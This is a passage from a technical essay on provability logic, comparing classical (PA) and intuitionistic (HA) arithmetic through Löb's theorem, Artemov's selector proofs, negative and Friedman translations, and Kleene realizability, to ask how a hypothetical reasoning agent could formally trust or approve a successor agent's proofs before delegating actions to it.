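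Löb's theorem does no harm here because its proof fails when carried out with explicit proofs. Let L be equivalent to □L → A, as before. From any proof p of L, one can construct a proof f(p) of A by applying p to the proof that p proves L. This replaces lines 1 to 8 of the table for Löb's theorem. Line 9 assumed □A → A, but explicit reflection provides only Prf(f(p), A) → A, for one p at a time. So for each particular p, HA proves Prf(p, L) → A. The argument stops at the next step, which requires □L → A, covering every p at once.

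A sentence can also refer to a particular proof of itself without contradiction. Let K be equivalent to "t does not code a proof of K", for a fixed number t. If t did code a proof of K, HA would prove both K and its negation. So if HA is consistent, t does not code a proof of K, and HA can verify this by computation and thereby prove K. That proof has a code different from t.

The escape depends on avoiding the claim that some proof exists. Onoprienko and Vereshchagin (2026), in *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions*, also treat proofs as objects, but their system can still express that a proof exists. In it, "find a proof of A" is a problem whose solutions are the Gödel numbers of PA proofs of A. Löb's theorem then becomes an algorithm that turns any proof of □A → A into a proof of A.

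### Knowing that A cannot be refuted

One could instead ask for something weaker than A. Artemov and Tudor Protopopescu's intuitionistic epistemic logic has an operator K for knowledge, where knowing A means having verified it. Its first characteristic law is A → KA, because on the constructive reading a proof of A is itself a verification. Its second is KA → ¬¬A, because a known statement cannot be false. The logic leaves out KA → A because a verification need not supply a proof.

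This seems to fit a helper's report well. M would treat the report as knowledge and conclude ¬¬A, which is often enough. For example, suppose A has the form "at every hour n, the pressure is within bounds", and M can check each hour by computation. Then ¬¬A implies A even in intuitionistic logic, because the claim about each hour is decidable, and a decidable claim that cannot be false is true.

K cannot be HA's own provability. If we replace K with □ in the second law and take A to be 0 = 1, the law becomes □(0 = 1) → ¬¬(0 = 1). HA refutes 0 = 1, so it also refutes ¬¬(0 = 1), and the law reduces to ¬□(0 = 1). This is HA's consistency statement, which HA cannot prove if it is consistent. Weakening the conclusion from A to ¬¬A therefore does not avoid the obstacle.

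If the first law holds, the second law also requires only consistency. Suppose □A and ¬A. By the first law, ¬A implies □¬A. Combined with □A, this gives □(0 = 1), which contradicts consistency. This proves □A → ¬¬A. But HA does not prove the first law for its own box either, so an agent would have to adopt both laws as new assumptions.

### Consistency one derivation at a time

If trusting every proof requires consistency, it matters whether a theory can establish its own consistency in some other form. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024) argues that PA can, if its consistency is treated as an infinite series of sentences N(0), N(1), N(2) and so on, where N(n) is "n does not code a PA proof of 0 = 1". A selector proof of the series consists of a program s, the selector, which takes n and returns a PA proof of N(n), and a single PA proof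 that s always succeeds, or ∀n Prf(s(n), N(n)).

Artemov links this to the constructive meaning of "for all". In Georg Kreisel's version, a constructive proof of ∀n F(n) is a method for proving each instance, together with a proof that the method works. Artemov's own argument, however, is in classical PA.

The selector works on a derivation D as follows:

1. It computes an upper bound on the logical complexity of the formulas in D.
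2. It constructs a truth predicate for formulas up to that complexity, which PA can do for any fixed level.
3. It proves that every formula in D is true in this sense.
4. It proves that 0 = 1 is not true in this sense, and concludes that D does not contain it.

Different derivations need different truth predicates, so the argument does not combine into a proof of ∀n N(n), which Gödel's theorem rules out. Gadsby shows that the need for different predicates is unavoidable, because if all the selector's proofs used axioms from one finite part of PA, PA could prove the general statement too.

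A selector proof is therefore weaker than a proof of the usual consistency sentence, ∀n N(n). Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, replies that the usual sentence is too strong. PA has nonstandard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than every natural number. In some of these models, an extra number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1", so PA cannot prove ∀n N(n). But consistency is a claim about actual derivations, and no extra number codes one.

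The mathematician Timothy Chow (2019), in *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, was not convinced by an earlier version of this argument. Gödel's theorem is itself about actual, finite derivations, since it shows that none in PA ends with the usual consistency sentence. Chow thought Artemov's real target was the assumption that any elementary consistency proof could be turned into a formal proof of that sentence. He thought accepting a scheme of proofs instead was tenable, but said logicians had long known of this option.

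A much simpler selector raises a more serious worry because it works equally well for inconsistent theories. It is Weaver's counterexample written as a program. If n codes a proof of 0 = 1, the selector derives N(n) from that contradiction. Otherwise, it returns the computation that confirms N(n). *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (Artemov 2019) quotes in full a message in which the philosopher Riki Heck showed that arithmetic with limited induction proves ∀n □N(n) for every theory that includes Robinson arithmetic, including PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

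Artemov answered that he had discussed ∀n □N(n) only in order to reject it as an account of consistency. Heck (2019) replied, in a second message under the same title, that Artemov's own proof was an informal proof of exactly this statement. In his 2024 paper, Artemov agrees that the simple selector produces a "fake proof" when n codes a contradiction, and he requires a selector to formalize a genuine argument that the derivation contains no contradiction. He adds that the usual approach needs a similar judgement, because PA can prove the "consistency" sentence built from Rosser's modified provability predicate, and logicians deny on informal grounds that this sentence expresses consistency.

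Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, makes the requirement more precise by having the selector find the finitely many axioms a derivation uses and then prove them consistent. He extends the result to the set theory ZF and to all extensions of PA whose axioms a program can recognize. But his construction does not assume that the extension is consistent, so it also applies to PA with 0 = 1 added. The stricter selector proof is therefore no more useful for distinguishing a sound theory from an inconsistent one. Artemov says the value of such a proof depends on how much one already trusts the theory.

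A result from Gadsby illustrates the limitation. Let F(n) be a condition that a computation can check. PA proves that "every instance of F is provable in PA" is equivalent to "if PA is consistent, then every instance of F holds". When F(n) is N(n), the second statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", so an agent that doubted PA would learn nothing from it.

### What an agent can use

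Artemov concludes that his result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, but it helps an agent like M less than this suggests. M can already confirm that a particular derivation does not end in 0 = 1 by checking the last line, without a selector. It needs to know that no derivation ends in 0 = 1, including those it has not seen. Grobner points out that selector proofs give no general way to infer that a statement is true from the fact that it is provable.

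Selectors are more useful for other general claims. Let A(n) be "the ship survives load n", and suppose M has a selector s that provably returns a proof of each A(n). When load 37 arrives, M runs s(37), checks the proof and acts on A(37). M can do this for every load it meets, even if it can never prove ∀n A(n). This gives M a limited form of reflectively coherent trust without a new axiom or licensing rule.

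If M had only proved ∀n □A(n), it would have to search for the proof of A(37). Artemov notes that to be sure this proof exists, one must also assume that PA does not prove false existence claims about numbers. With a selector s, M does not need this assumption, because explicit reflection lets it infer A(37) from Prf(s(37), A(37)). An agent that reasons in HA can often extract a selector from its constructive proofs, but M still has to run the selector and check the result each time.

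Delegation is different because M has to approve M′ before the proofs exist. M can prove that for every p, the sentence Prf(p, A) → A has a proof, but it cannot conclude that A holds whenever M′ finds a p. M could check each proof if M′ had to submit it before acting, but M′ would then be an assistant again.

Selectors also do not, in general, let M approve a stronger successor. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently observed that PA has no selector proof of consistency for PA plus the usual consistency sentence. PA has one for some theories stronger than itself, such as PA plus slow consistency, a weakened consistency statement. Even for those theories, M would learn only that each derivation provably avoids contradiction.

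A classical M can fully approve a successor that uses only a fixed finite part W of PA's axioms. PA proves reflection for W, so M can show that all of the successor's conclusions will be true without seeing the proofs. But the successor would have to reason in a weaker theory than M does.

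## Translations between classical and intuitionistic arithmetic

HA has so far faced the same limits as PA, and comparing the two theories directly helps explain why. In the 1930s Kurt Gödel and Gerhard Gentzen each found a way to rewrite arithmetical sentences so that every proof in PA becomes a proof in HA. In 1977 Harvey Friedman added another translation, which often lets us recover the original sentence. These translations let us work out which claims about a successor a classical agent can prove but a constructive agent can't, and whether trusting HA requires weaker assumptions than trusting PA.

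### The negative translation

Gödel and Gentzen's method, the negative translation, replaces "or" and "exists" with expressions that are equivalent to them in classical logic. Moschovakis (2021), in *Calibrating the negative interpretation*, uses Gentzen's version, which leaves everything else alone. If A<sup>N</sup> is the translation of A, the clauses are:

| Sentence | Translation |
|---|---|
| an equation s = t | s = t |
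| A ∧ B | A<sup>N</sup> ∧ B<sup>N</sup> |
| A → B | A<sup>N</sup> → B<sup>N</sup> |
| ¬A | ¬A<sup>N</sup> |
| ∀x A(x) | ∀x A<sup>N</sup>(x) |
| A ∨ B | ¬(¬A<sup>N</sup> ∧ ¬B<sup>N</sup>) |
| ∃x A(x) | ¬∀x ¬A<sup>N</sup>(x) |

Some versions, such as the one in *On the Limits of Recursive Characterizations in the Refined A-Translation* (2026), also put "not not" before each equation. This makes no difference in arithmetic, because HA can decide equations.

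For example, let H be the sentence ∃t Halt(t), or "program e halts", where Halt(t) means that e has halted by step t. Its translation H<sup>N</sup> is ¬∀t ¬Halt(t). HA does not prove H ∨ ¬H for every program e, but it does prove the translation, ¬(¬H<sup>N</sup> ∧ ¬¬H<sup>N</sup>), because this has the form "not both X and not X". The translation means only that H and ¬H cannot both fail, whereas H ∨ ¬H means that one of them holds.

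PA is HA plus the law "if not not A, then A", so the main task is to check that HA proves this law for every translated formula. HA proves it for equations because they are decidable, and for negations because three "nots" in a row reduce to one in intuitionistic logic. Now suppose ∀x B(x) cannot be false. Then no single B(x) can be false. Since B(x) is a shorter translated formula, the law already holds for it, and every B(x) is true. "And" and "if" work similarly. The translation turns "or" and "exists" into negations, so the negation case covers them.

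The axioms about numbers still need to be checked. Selinger (1992) points out in *Friedman's A-Translation* that all of them except induction are equations or simple combinations of equations, so HA proves their translations. Induction for A translates into induction for A<sup>N</sup>, which is an axiom of HA. So if PA proves A, HA proves A<sup>N</sup>. The converse also holds, because PA contains HA and proves that A and A<sup>N</sup> are equivalent.

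A simpler translation puts "not not" in front of the whole sentence. Valery Glivenko showed in 1929 that this works for propositional logic, which has no quantifiers. It fails in general because ∀x ¬¬B(x) does not intuitionistically imply ¬¬∀x B(x).

### Consistent together

The sentence 0 = 1 is its own translation. If PA proved it, HA would prove it too, so PA is consistent if HA is. The converse holds because PA contains HA.

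HA can carry out this argument itself. A program can convert a PA proof of A into an HA proof of A<sup>N</sup> one line at a time, and HA proves by induction on the length of the proof that the conversion works. HA therefore proves, for every A:

□<sub>PA</sub>A → □<sub>HA</sub>A<sup>N</sup>

When A is 0 = 1, this gives "if HA is consistent, then PA is consistent". A designer who chose HA out of fear that PA might be inconsistent would therefore gain nothing. According to Moschovakis, Gödel concluded that intuitionistic arithmetic contains classical arithmetic, under what he called a "somewhat deviant" interpretation.

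### Friedman's A-translation

Suppose PA proves that a search succeeds, ∃y F(x, y) = 0, where a bounded computation can evaluate F. The negative translation shows only that HA proves ¬¬∃y F(x, y) = 0, which means it is impossible that the search never succeeds. An agent waiting for the result would like to drop the double negation.

HA is closed under Markov's rule, meaning that if HA proves ¬¬∃y F(x, y) = 0, then it also proves ∃y F(x, y) = 0. Leivant (1985), in *Syntactic translations and provably recursive functions*, credits the result to Georg Kreisel. The older proofs required a delicate analysis of HA. Friedman (1978), in *Classically and intuitionistically provably recursive functions*, replaced them with a short argument about rewriting formulas.

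Friedman's A-translation fixes a formula, here called C because A is already in use, and replaces every atomic formula B with B ∨ C. Absurdity, ⊥, counts as atomic, so it becomes ⊥ ∨ C, which is equivalent to C. Since ¬B abbreviates B → ⊥, its translation is equivalent to "if the translation of B, then C". If HA proves a sentence, it also proves the sentence's A-translation, because the only special rule for ⊥ in intuitionistic logic is that anything follows from it, and every translated formula likewise follows from C.

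The proof of Markov's rule then takes C to be the very formula we want, ∃y F(x, y) = 0:

1. HA proves ¬¬∃y F(x, y) = 0, which is (∃y F(x, y) = 0 → ⊥) → ⊥.
2. The A-translation of ∃y F(x, y) = 0 is ∃y (F(x, y) = 0 ∨ C). This is equivalent to C, since both alternatives lead to C.
3. The A-translation of line 1 is therefore equivalent to (C → C) → C, and HA proves it.
4. C → C is trivially true, so HA proves C.

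Since x was arbitrary, PA and HA prove the same Π<sub>2</sub> sentences, which are those of the form ∀x ∃y F(x, y) = 0. In Friedman's terms, if PA proves that a program halts on every input, HA proves it too. Selinger's example is the theorem that there are infinitely many primes, meaning that for every x there is a prime y ≥ x. The best-known proof starts with "suppose not", but by Friedman's result HA proves the theorem too.

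Markov's rule applies only to theorems. The corresponding implication, ¬¬∃y F(x, y) = 0 → ∃y F(x, y) = 0, is Markov's principle, which HA does not prove in general. A constructive agent can therefore drop the double negation from ¬¬∃y F(x, y) = 0 if it has proved that statement, but not always if it has only derived it under an assumption. Classical predicate logic, by contrast, proves the implication corresponding to each of its nontrivial admissible rules, according to the lecture handout *Markov's Principle, Markov's Rule*.

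### Two safety claims about a successor

Suppose M tries to prove that its successor M′ never outputs a forbidden action. Let F(n) = 0 mean that the output of M′ at step n is not on the forbidden list. M can check whether F(n) = 0 for any given n by running M′ for n steps. The claim to prove is ∀n F(n) = 0, which contains no "or" or "exists", so it is its own negative translation. If PA proves the claim, then HA proves it too, and showing this does not require Friedman's method.

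M may also need to prove that on every input M′ halts with an output that passes some test. Let G(x, t) = 0 mean that t codes a complete run of M′ on input x with a passing output. The claim is then ∀x ∃t G(x, t) = 0. A classical M might prove it by assuming that some input has no such run and deriving a contradiction. The negative translation turns this into an HA proof that no input lacks such a run, and Friedman's argument then gives an HA proof that every input has one.

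PA proves everything HA proves, so a classical agent and a constructive agent can prove exactly the same claims of both kinds. If M's licensing rule requires proofs only of such claims, replacing PA with HA does not change which actions M could ever get a permit for.

The consistency of HA is also a claim of this kind, because it is the claim that no number codes an HA proof of 0 = 1. If PA proved it, HA would too, but Gödel's second theorem rules that out if HA is consistent. So an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove that a successor reasoning in HA is even consistent.

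For any Π<sub>2</sub> sentence A, HA proves that A is provable in PA if and only if it is provable in HA (□<sub>PA</sub>A ↔ □<sub>HA</sub>A). Frittaion uses this equivalence to transfer Löb's theorem for Π<sub>2</sub> sentences from PA to HA, although the direct proof for HA covers all sentences.

A constructive M can therefore use a classical helper. *When Agda met Vampire* (2026) describes a working combination of Agda, a constructive proof assistant, and Vampire, an automatic prover that reasons classically. The method covers premises of the form "if these basic facts hold, then so does that one". Vampire assumes that the goal G is false and looks for a contradiction, and a trick similar to Friedman's turns the resulting proof into a constructive proof of G. As with a constructive helper, M still needs the proof itself, not just a report that one exists.

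### What it costs to trust HA

M's designers might add the reflection schema for HA as axioms, hoping that trust in constructive proofs is a smaller assumption than trust in classical ones. Let HA* be HA plus every sentence □<sub>HA</sub>A → A, and let PA* be PA plus every sentence □<sub>PA</sub>A → A. HA* proves the negative translation of every theorem of PA*.

The logic and the axioms of PA translate as before, so only the new axioms need checking. The translation of □<sub>PA</sub>A → A is (□<sub>PA</sub>A)<sup>N</sup> → A<sup>N</sup>. Since □<sub>PA</sub>A says that some number passes a decidable test, HA proves that its translation is equivalent to ¬¬□<sub>PA</sub>A, a fact that Ardeshir and Mojtahedi (2014), in *The Σ₁-Provability Logic of HA*, also use. HA* can then reason as follows:

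1. □<sub>PA</sub>A → □<sub>HA</sub>A<sup>N</sup>, because HA can verify the conversion of proofs.
2. □<sub>HA</sub>A<sup>N</sup> → A<sup>N</sup>, which is one of the new axioms of HA*.
3. □<sub>PA</sub>A → A<sup>N</sup>, from lines 1 and 2.
4. ¬¬□<sub>PA</sub>A → ¬¬A<sup>N</sup>, from line 3.
5. ¬¬□<sub>PA</sub>A → A<sup>N</sup>, because double negations cancel for translated sentences.

Line 5 is the translated axiom, so if PA* were inconsistent, HA* would be too. Conversely, PA* contains HA*, since every HA proof is also a PA proof. Designers who accept the reflection schema for HA therefore take on the same risk of inconsistency as those who accept it for PA, and they also accept the translation of everything PA* proves.

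HA and PA remain alike in this respect when the step is repeated. Suppose we add the reflection schema to HA, then add the schema for the resulting theory, and continue through infinitely many stages. Frittaion shows that the theorems obtained this way are exactly those that follow from HA plus all true claims of the form ∀n F(n) = 0. Solomon Feferman had already proved the corresponding result for PA.

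Uniform reflection is a stronger schema that applies to formulas with a variable: for every x, if A(x) is provable, then A(x). Feferman showed that repeating it over PA eventually yields every true sentence of arithmetic. Repeating it over HA yields the negative translation of every true sentence but, as Frittaion argues, still not Markov's principle. An agent could not use this as a method for finding truths, because no program can list exactly the suitable sequences of stages.

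### Stronger theories and weaker ones

Both translations extend beyond arithmetic if the theory can prove the translations of its own axioms, but some theories can't. Moschovakis considers constructive theories of numbers and functions. With excluded middle added, these theories prove that for any function α there is a function β that indicates, for each x, whether α(x, y) = 0 for every y. Stephen Kleene's formal version of Brouwer's analysis can neither prove nor refute the negative translation of this claim.

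Set theory offers a wider choice of axioms. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is the standard classical theory of sets, and it is far stronger than PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Set Theory* entry on constructive versions describes two main alternatives. Intuitionistic ZF (IZF) keeps as much of ZF as intuitionistic logic allows. It has to replace the usual axiom of foundation, for example, because that axiom would bring back cases of excluded middle. Constructive ZF (CZF) also weakens two axioms for forming sets:

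- *Separation* picks out the members of a given set that satisfy some condition. CZF allows only conditions whose quantifiers range over sets already given, not over the whole universe of sets.
- *Power set* collects all the subsets of a given set. CZF has a weaker axiom instead, which still guarantees a set of all functions from one given set to another.

Friedman proved in 1973 that IZF is as strong as ZF. *A Guide to Krivine Realizability for Set Theory* (2023) first removes the axiom of extensionality and simulates it with a defined relation, then applies a double-negation translation. The translation of the power set axiom does not seem to be provable, so a weaker version has to take its place. Friedman also found that ZF and IZF prove the same programs to halt on every input.

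CZF is much weaker. It has the same strength as ID<sub>1</sub>, a classical theory that adds one inductive definition to arithmetic. It is therefore stronger than PA but far weaker than second-order arithmetic, which has variables for sets of numbers.

| Classical theory | Constructive theory | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| PA | HA | equal strength |
| ZF | IZF | equal strength |
| ZF | CZF | CZF is much weaker |
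| ID<sub>1</sub> | CZF | equal strength |

An agent M that reasons in ZF can prove that CZF is consistent, so it can approve in advance some conclusions of a successor M′ that reasons in CZF. Suppose M′ proves a false claim of the form ∀n F(n) = 0, where F is computable. Then F(k) ≠ 0 for some k, and CZF can prove this by computing F(k), which makes CZF inconsistent. Since M has proved that CZF is consistent, it knows that every such claim M′ proves will be true.

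M could not do this for a successor that reasons in IZF. If ZF proved IZF consistent, it would also prove itself consistent, because the proof that the two theories are equally strong is elementary enough to carry out in ZF. But M could do it for a successor that reasons in ID<sub>1</sub> with excluded middle, because that theory is weaker, just as a classical M can approve a successor that uses only finitely many axioms of PA.

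The choice of logic can affect how strong a list of axioms is. For example, adding excluded middle to CZF gives ZF. This is partly because, with excluded middle, every subset of a set X corresponds to a function that assigns 1 to the members of the subset and 0 to the rest of X. The set of all functions from X to {0, 1} then gives the power set of X. Intuitionistic logic does not allow this step, which keeps CZF's axioms weak.

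But axioms other than excluded middle can also make CZF stronger. *CZF and Second Order Arithmetic* (2015) shows that CZF with unrestricted separation is as strong as second-order arithmetic, and CZF with power set is stronger than Zermelo's original set theory. For some axioms, the choice of logic doesn't affect strength. Kripke–Platek set theory (KP) omits power set and restricts separation even in its classical form, and *Indefiniteness in semi-intuitionistic set theories* (2014) notes that its classical and intuitionistic versions are equally strong. Both have the strength of CZF.

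Two theories of equal strength can prove different sentences. *A simple computational interpretation of set theory* (2010) gives interpretations in both directions between ID<sub>1</sub> and a version of CZF that preserve Π<sub>2</sub> sentences, but ID<sub>1</sub> proves Markov's principle and CZF does not.

### Where PA and HA disagree

PA can prove some slightly more complicated safety claims about a successor that HA cannot. Suppose M′ runs whatever program x it receives. It keeps a valve closed while x is running and opens it permanently if x halts. M tries to prove that for every x there is a time t after which the valve never moves. PA proves this easily. If x halts, let t be the moment the valve opens, and if x never halts, let t be 0.

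HA cannot prove this statement, because a constructive proof would provide a method for finding t from x, and running x until time t would then show whether x ever halts. Alan Turing showed that no program can decide this for all x. HA does prove the negative translation, which means that no x can lack such a time. M could therefore establish that the valve cannot fail to settle, but not when it will have settled.

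The claim about the valve has the form "for every x there is a t such that for every later s", which has one more quantifier than a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence. In *Conservation theorems on semi-classical arithmetic*, Fujiwara and Kurahashi (2023) show that to prove every claim of this form that PA proves, a theory between HA and PA must prove excluded middle for every statement ∃n F(n) = 0. Adding just these cases of excluded middle to HA is enough. Each further alternation between "for all" and "exists" requires excluded middle for statements with one more alternation.

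Disjunctive trust runs into the same difficulty. Suppose a classical M has proved A ∨ □A, where A is the statement that its ship survives every load. The negative translation gives a constructive agent only "A and □A cannot both fail", from which it cannot determine which one holds. If A has the form ∀n F(n) = 0, we can do a little better, because PA also proves ∀n ∃p (F(n) = 0 ∨ Prf(p, A)). This is a Π<sub>2</sub> sentence, so HA proves it too. For any particular load n, the constructive agent can then compute either that the ship survives n or a number p that codes a proof of A. But if the computation keeps returning the first answer, the agent has only checked individual loads, and it needs an answer for all loads before it launches the ship.

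## Realizability: extracting programs and decisions from proofs

Realizability uses programs to keep the constructive content of "or" and "exists" that the negative translation discards. Stephen Kleene introduced the method in 1945. According to Moschovakis and Vafeiadou's *Intuitionistic Mathematics and Logic* (2020), he took up a remark by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays that "there is a number with property A" is an incomplete statement, which one completes by giving the number or a procedure for finding it. Kleene extended this idea to every sentence of arithmetic.

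### Kleene's clauses

A realizer of a sentence is a natural number that carries the sentence's computational content. The number may code a pair of other numbers, written (a, b), or it may code a program. Kleene's definition has one clause for each kind of sentence:

| Sentence | The number n realizes it if |
|---|---|
| s = t | the equation is true |
| A ∧ B | n codes a pair (a, b), where a realizes A and b realizes B |
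| A ∨ B | n codes a pair (a, b), where a = 0 and b realizes A, or a ≠ 0 and b realizes B |
| A → B | program n halts on every realizer of A and returns a realizer of B |
| ¬A | no number realizes A |
| ∀x A(x) | program n halts on every number m and returns a realizer of A(m) |
| ∃x A(x) | n codes a pair (m, b), where b realizes A(m) |

The table follows the intuitionistic explanation of "or", "if" and the other logical words, but replaces proofs with numbers and methods with programs. For example, a program that divides a number by 2 and checks the remainder gives a realizer of "every number is even or odd".

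Let Halts(x) mean that program x halts on its own number x as input. A realizer of ∀x (Halts(x) ∨ ¬Halts(x)) would be a program that decides which programs halt in this way, and Turing showed that there is no such program. So this case of excluded middle has no realizer, and by the clause for "not", every number realizes its negation.

A realizer of a pure safety claim gives M no information beyond the fact that the claim is true. Suppose A is "the ship survives every load", written as ∀n F(n) = 0 with F computable. If A is true, any program that halts on every input realizes it, and if A is false, nothing does.

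### From a proof to a program

Kleene conjectured that every theorem of HA has a realizer, and his student David Nelson proved it. Nelson's argument goes through a proof line by line. Each axiom has a realizer, and each rule produces a realizer of its conclusion from realizers of its premises. For modus ponens, one runs the realizer of A → B on the realizer of A. For a proof that assumes A and derives B, one writes a program that takes a realizer of A as input. If the proof uses A twice, the program reads its input twice. For induction, one gets a realizer of A(n) by starting with the realizer of A(0) and applying the program for the induction step n times.

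In *Uniform Realizability Interpretations*, Berger and Oliva (2026) prove a soundness theorem that covers a family of such methods, including Kleene's. The rules of intuitionistic logic work the same way throughout the family, so only the axioms about numbers have to be checked separately for each method. The theorem also distinguishes the source theory, in which the original proofs are written, from the target theory, which proves that the extracted programs work. For Kleene's method, HA can be both. If M has an HA proof of A, it can extract a number e and prove in HA that e realizes A.

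Nelson's theorem also shows that whatever HA derives from realizable assumptions is realizable. Since 0 = 1 has no realizer, adding realizable axioms to HA never produces a contradiction.

### A program for the reflection schema

A realizer of □A is a pair whose first member p codes a proof of A. Nelson's construction gives a program, Extract, that takes p, works through the coded proof, and returns a realizer of its last line, A. The procedure that takes p from a realizer of □A and runs Extract on it therefore realizes □A → A. This procedure is the same for every A, so a single program realizes every instance of the reflection schema.

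This program implements the decoding method that made reflection look constructively obvious. But by Löb's theorem, HA proves □A → A only when it proves A, so HA can describe the program but cannot prove it correct.

The case where A is 0 = 1 shows this most clearly. Take any number e. The claim that e realizes □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the following:

*(C) If p codes a proof of 0 = 1, then program e halts on p and returns a realizer of 0 = 1.*

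HA can reason about (C) as follows:

1. Nothing realizes 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 is a false equation.
2. If some p coded a proof of 0 = 1, then by (C) program e would return a realizer of 0 = 1, which contradicts line 1.
3. So (C) implies that no p codes a proof of 0 = 1, which is the consistency of HA.
4. Conversely, if HA is consistent, there is no such p, and (C) holds because e never has to do anything.

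HA therefore proves, for every program e, that (C) is equivalent to HA's consistency. By the second incompleteness theorem, if HA is consistent, it cannot prove (C) for any e, so writing a better program would not help. A program that loops forever on every input realizes this instance of reflection just as well as Extract does.

HA cannot carry out Nelson's argument in general because it is an induction whose hypothesis is "Extract has found a realizer for every line so far". As *Computability and analysis* (2012) explains, the language of arithmetic can express "n realizes B" for each sentence B. But no single formula does this for all B, for much the same reason that no formula defines truth for the whole language.

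The difficulty also affects sentences that M cares about. Let A be "for every temperature x there is a valve setting y that keeps the pressure within bounds", in the form ∀x ∃y F(x, y) = 0. M builds M′ to look for a proof of A, extract a controller from it and run the controller. Before switching M′ on, M wants to prove that any controller M′ extracts from a proof of A will work. A working controller returns a suitable y for every x, so A is true if the controller works. M's claim therefore implies □A → A, and HA proves the claim only if it also proves A, in which case M could have extracted the controller itself.

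Once M′ has found a particular proof p, HA can prove that the controller extracted from p works, but M needs p to construct that argument. As before, the argument works for any one given proof but not for all proofs at once. Realizability gives M a program that leads from □A to A, but the unprovable part is now the claim that this program is correct.

M could approve in advance all the controllers of a successor that uses only axioms with code numbers up to a fixed bound, though such a successor is weaker than M. Litak and Visser note in *Lewis meets Brouwer* (2017) that HA, like PA, proves reflection for proofs that use only these axioms. Nelson's theorem turns this HA proof into a program that HA can prove correct.

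M's designers might also add the consistency of HA as an axiom. Programs can still be extracted from proofs, because a true consistency claim needs no computational content. Berger and Oliva make a similar observation about axioms built only from predicates without computational content. Each of these axioms is its own interpretation, so the target theory must include it too. Designers who use the consistency axiom to certify M's programs therefore assume it both in M's theory and in the theory used to check M.

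### The disjunction and existence properties

If HA proves A ∨ B, Nelson's theorem gives a pair (a, b) that picks out one of the two sentences and realizes it. But a realizable sentence need not be a theorem of HA, as the reflection schema shows. To prove that HA has the disjunction property, Kleene strengthened the definition so that it also keeps track of provability. Moschovakis and Vafeiadou report that he changed the clauses for "or", "exists" and "if":

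- For A ∨ B, HA must also prove the sentence that the pair picks out.
- For ∃x A(x), HA must also prove A(m) for the number m in the pair.
- For A → B, the program has to handle a realizer of A only if HA also proves A.

Every theorem of HA still has a realizer in the new sense. Modus ponens needs care because a program that realizes A → B may now fail on some realizers of A. But when a proof uses modus ponens, A is already a theorem of HA, so the program must work on A's realizer.

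Both properties follow directly. If HA proves A ∨ B, some pair (a, b) realizes it in the new sense, and HA proves A if a = 0 and B otherwise. If HA proves ∃x A(x), its realizer contains a number m for which HA proves A(m). M can obtain the pair by running the extraction on its own proof, and can then search for a proof of A, B or A(m), depending on the pair.

The method also works when the choice depends on an input. If HA proves ∀x ∃y A(x, y), there is a computable function that takes any number x and returns a number y for which HA proves A(x, y).

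### Acting on "A, or A is provable"

Disjunctive trust requires that M be able to act on A ∨ □A. This requirement can fail in PA even with the wider licensing rule, which accepts □<sub>PA</sub>A as well as A. Let G be the Gödel sentence for PA, for which PA proves G ↔ ¬□<sub>PA</sub>G. PA proves ¬□<sub>PA</sub>G ∨ □<sub>PA</sub>G by excluded middle, and this is equivalent to G ∨ □<sub>PA</sub>G.

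But PA proves neither side, assuming it is consistent and proves no false claims of the form "some proof exists". If PA proved G, it would also prove □<sub>PA</sub>G by necessitation, which contradicts G. If PA proved □<sub>PA</sub>G, then G would really have a proof, which we have ruled out. A classical M with G as its permit therefore has a proof of the disjunction but cannot use it.

This cannot happen in HA. Suppose HA proves A ∨ □A for some sentence A. By the disjunction property, it proves A or it proves □A. If it proves □A, the existence property gives a number p that codes a proof of A, so HA proves A in both cases.

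Let G be the Gödel sentence for HA. If HA proved G ∨ □G, it would prove G and be inconsistent. So if HA is consistent, it does not prove this disjunction. Litak and Visser use a similar argument to show that no consistent extension of HA with the disjunction property can prove "G or not G" for its own Gödel sentence G.

A constructive M that has proved A ∨ □A can thus search for a proof of A and will eventually find one. It then acts on A itself in the same theory, without a new axiom or a wider licensing rule. In this sense the problem of disjunctive trust disappears in HA, and of the four demands, disjunctive trust is the best case for the constructive proposal.

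However, the gain is smaller than it looks. In the example with G, the classical M proves a disjunction it cannot act on, while the constructive M doesn't prove the disjunction. Neither launches the ship, although G is true. HA also has no advantage when M has proved □A outright. If PA never proves that a proof exists when none does, a classical M that has proved □<sub>PA</sub>A can also find a proof of A by searching.

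A classical M could settle for a provisional decision instead. Berger and Oliva describe a version of realizability, due to Aschieri and Berardi, that extracts programs from proofs with a limited use of excluded middle. These proofs can use "some n passes this test, or none does" whenever the test is computable. The extracted program keeps a record of numbers known to pass and assumes that none does until it finds one. Given G ∨ □<sub>PA</sub>G, it starts by assuming that G has no proof and answers "G". This answer is correct and the program never revises it, but M cannot tell it apart from an answer that the program will later revise.

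### How long the search can take

The search for a proof of A can be impractically long even when M's proof of A ∨ □A is short. For a huge number N, such as 10 to the power 10<sup>100</sup>, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence A equivalent to "no number below N codes a proof of A".

If some number below N coded a proof of A, then A would be false and HA could refute it by a finite computation, so HA would be inconsistent. So if HA is consistent, no number below N codes a proof of A, and HA can prove A by checking those numbers one at a time. Every proof of A therefore has a code of at least N. If the coding writes each symbol as a fixed number of digits, the shortest proof has on the order of 10<sup>100</sup> symbols.

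□A has a short proof in HA, though. Either some number below N codes a proof of A or none does. This question is bounded, so HA can reason by cases without working out which one holds. In the first case, A is provable because that number codes a proof of it. In the second, a finite check confirms that there is no such number, and this check yields a proof of A.

M therefore has a short proof of □A, and so of A ∨ □A, but it cannot feasibly find a proof of A. If a bound on the search is a computable function of M's proof, and HA can prove that this function always returns a value, then we can define N with faster-growing functions so that the search exceeds the bound. The sentence A is artificial, but it fits Weaver's description of reflective trust, where M can show that a proof exists but cannot feasibly produce it. Here a constructive M still needs the wider licensing rule to act.

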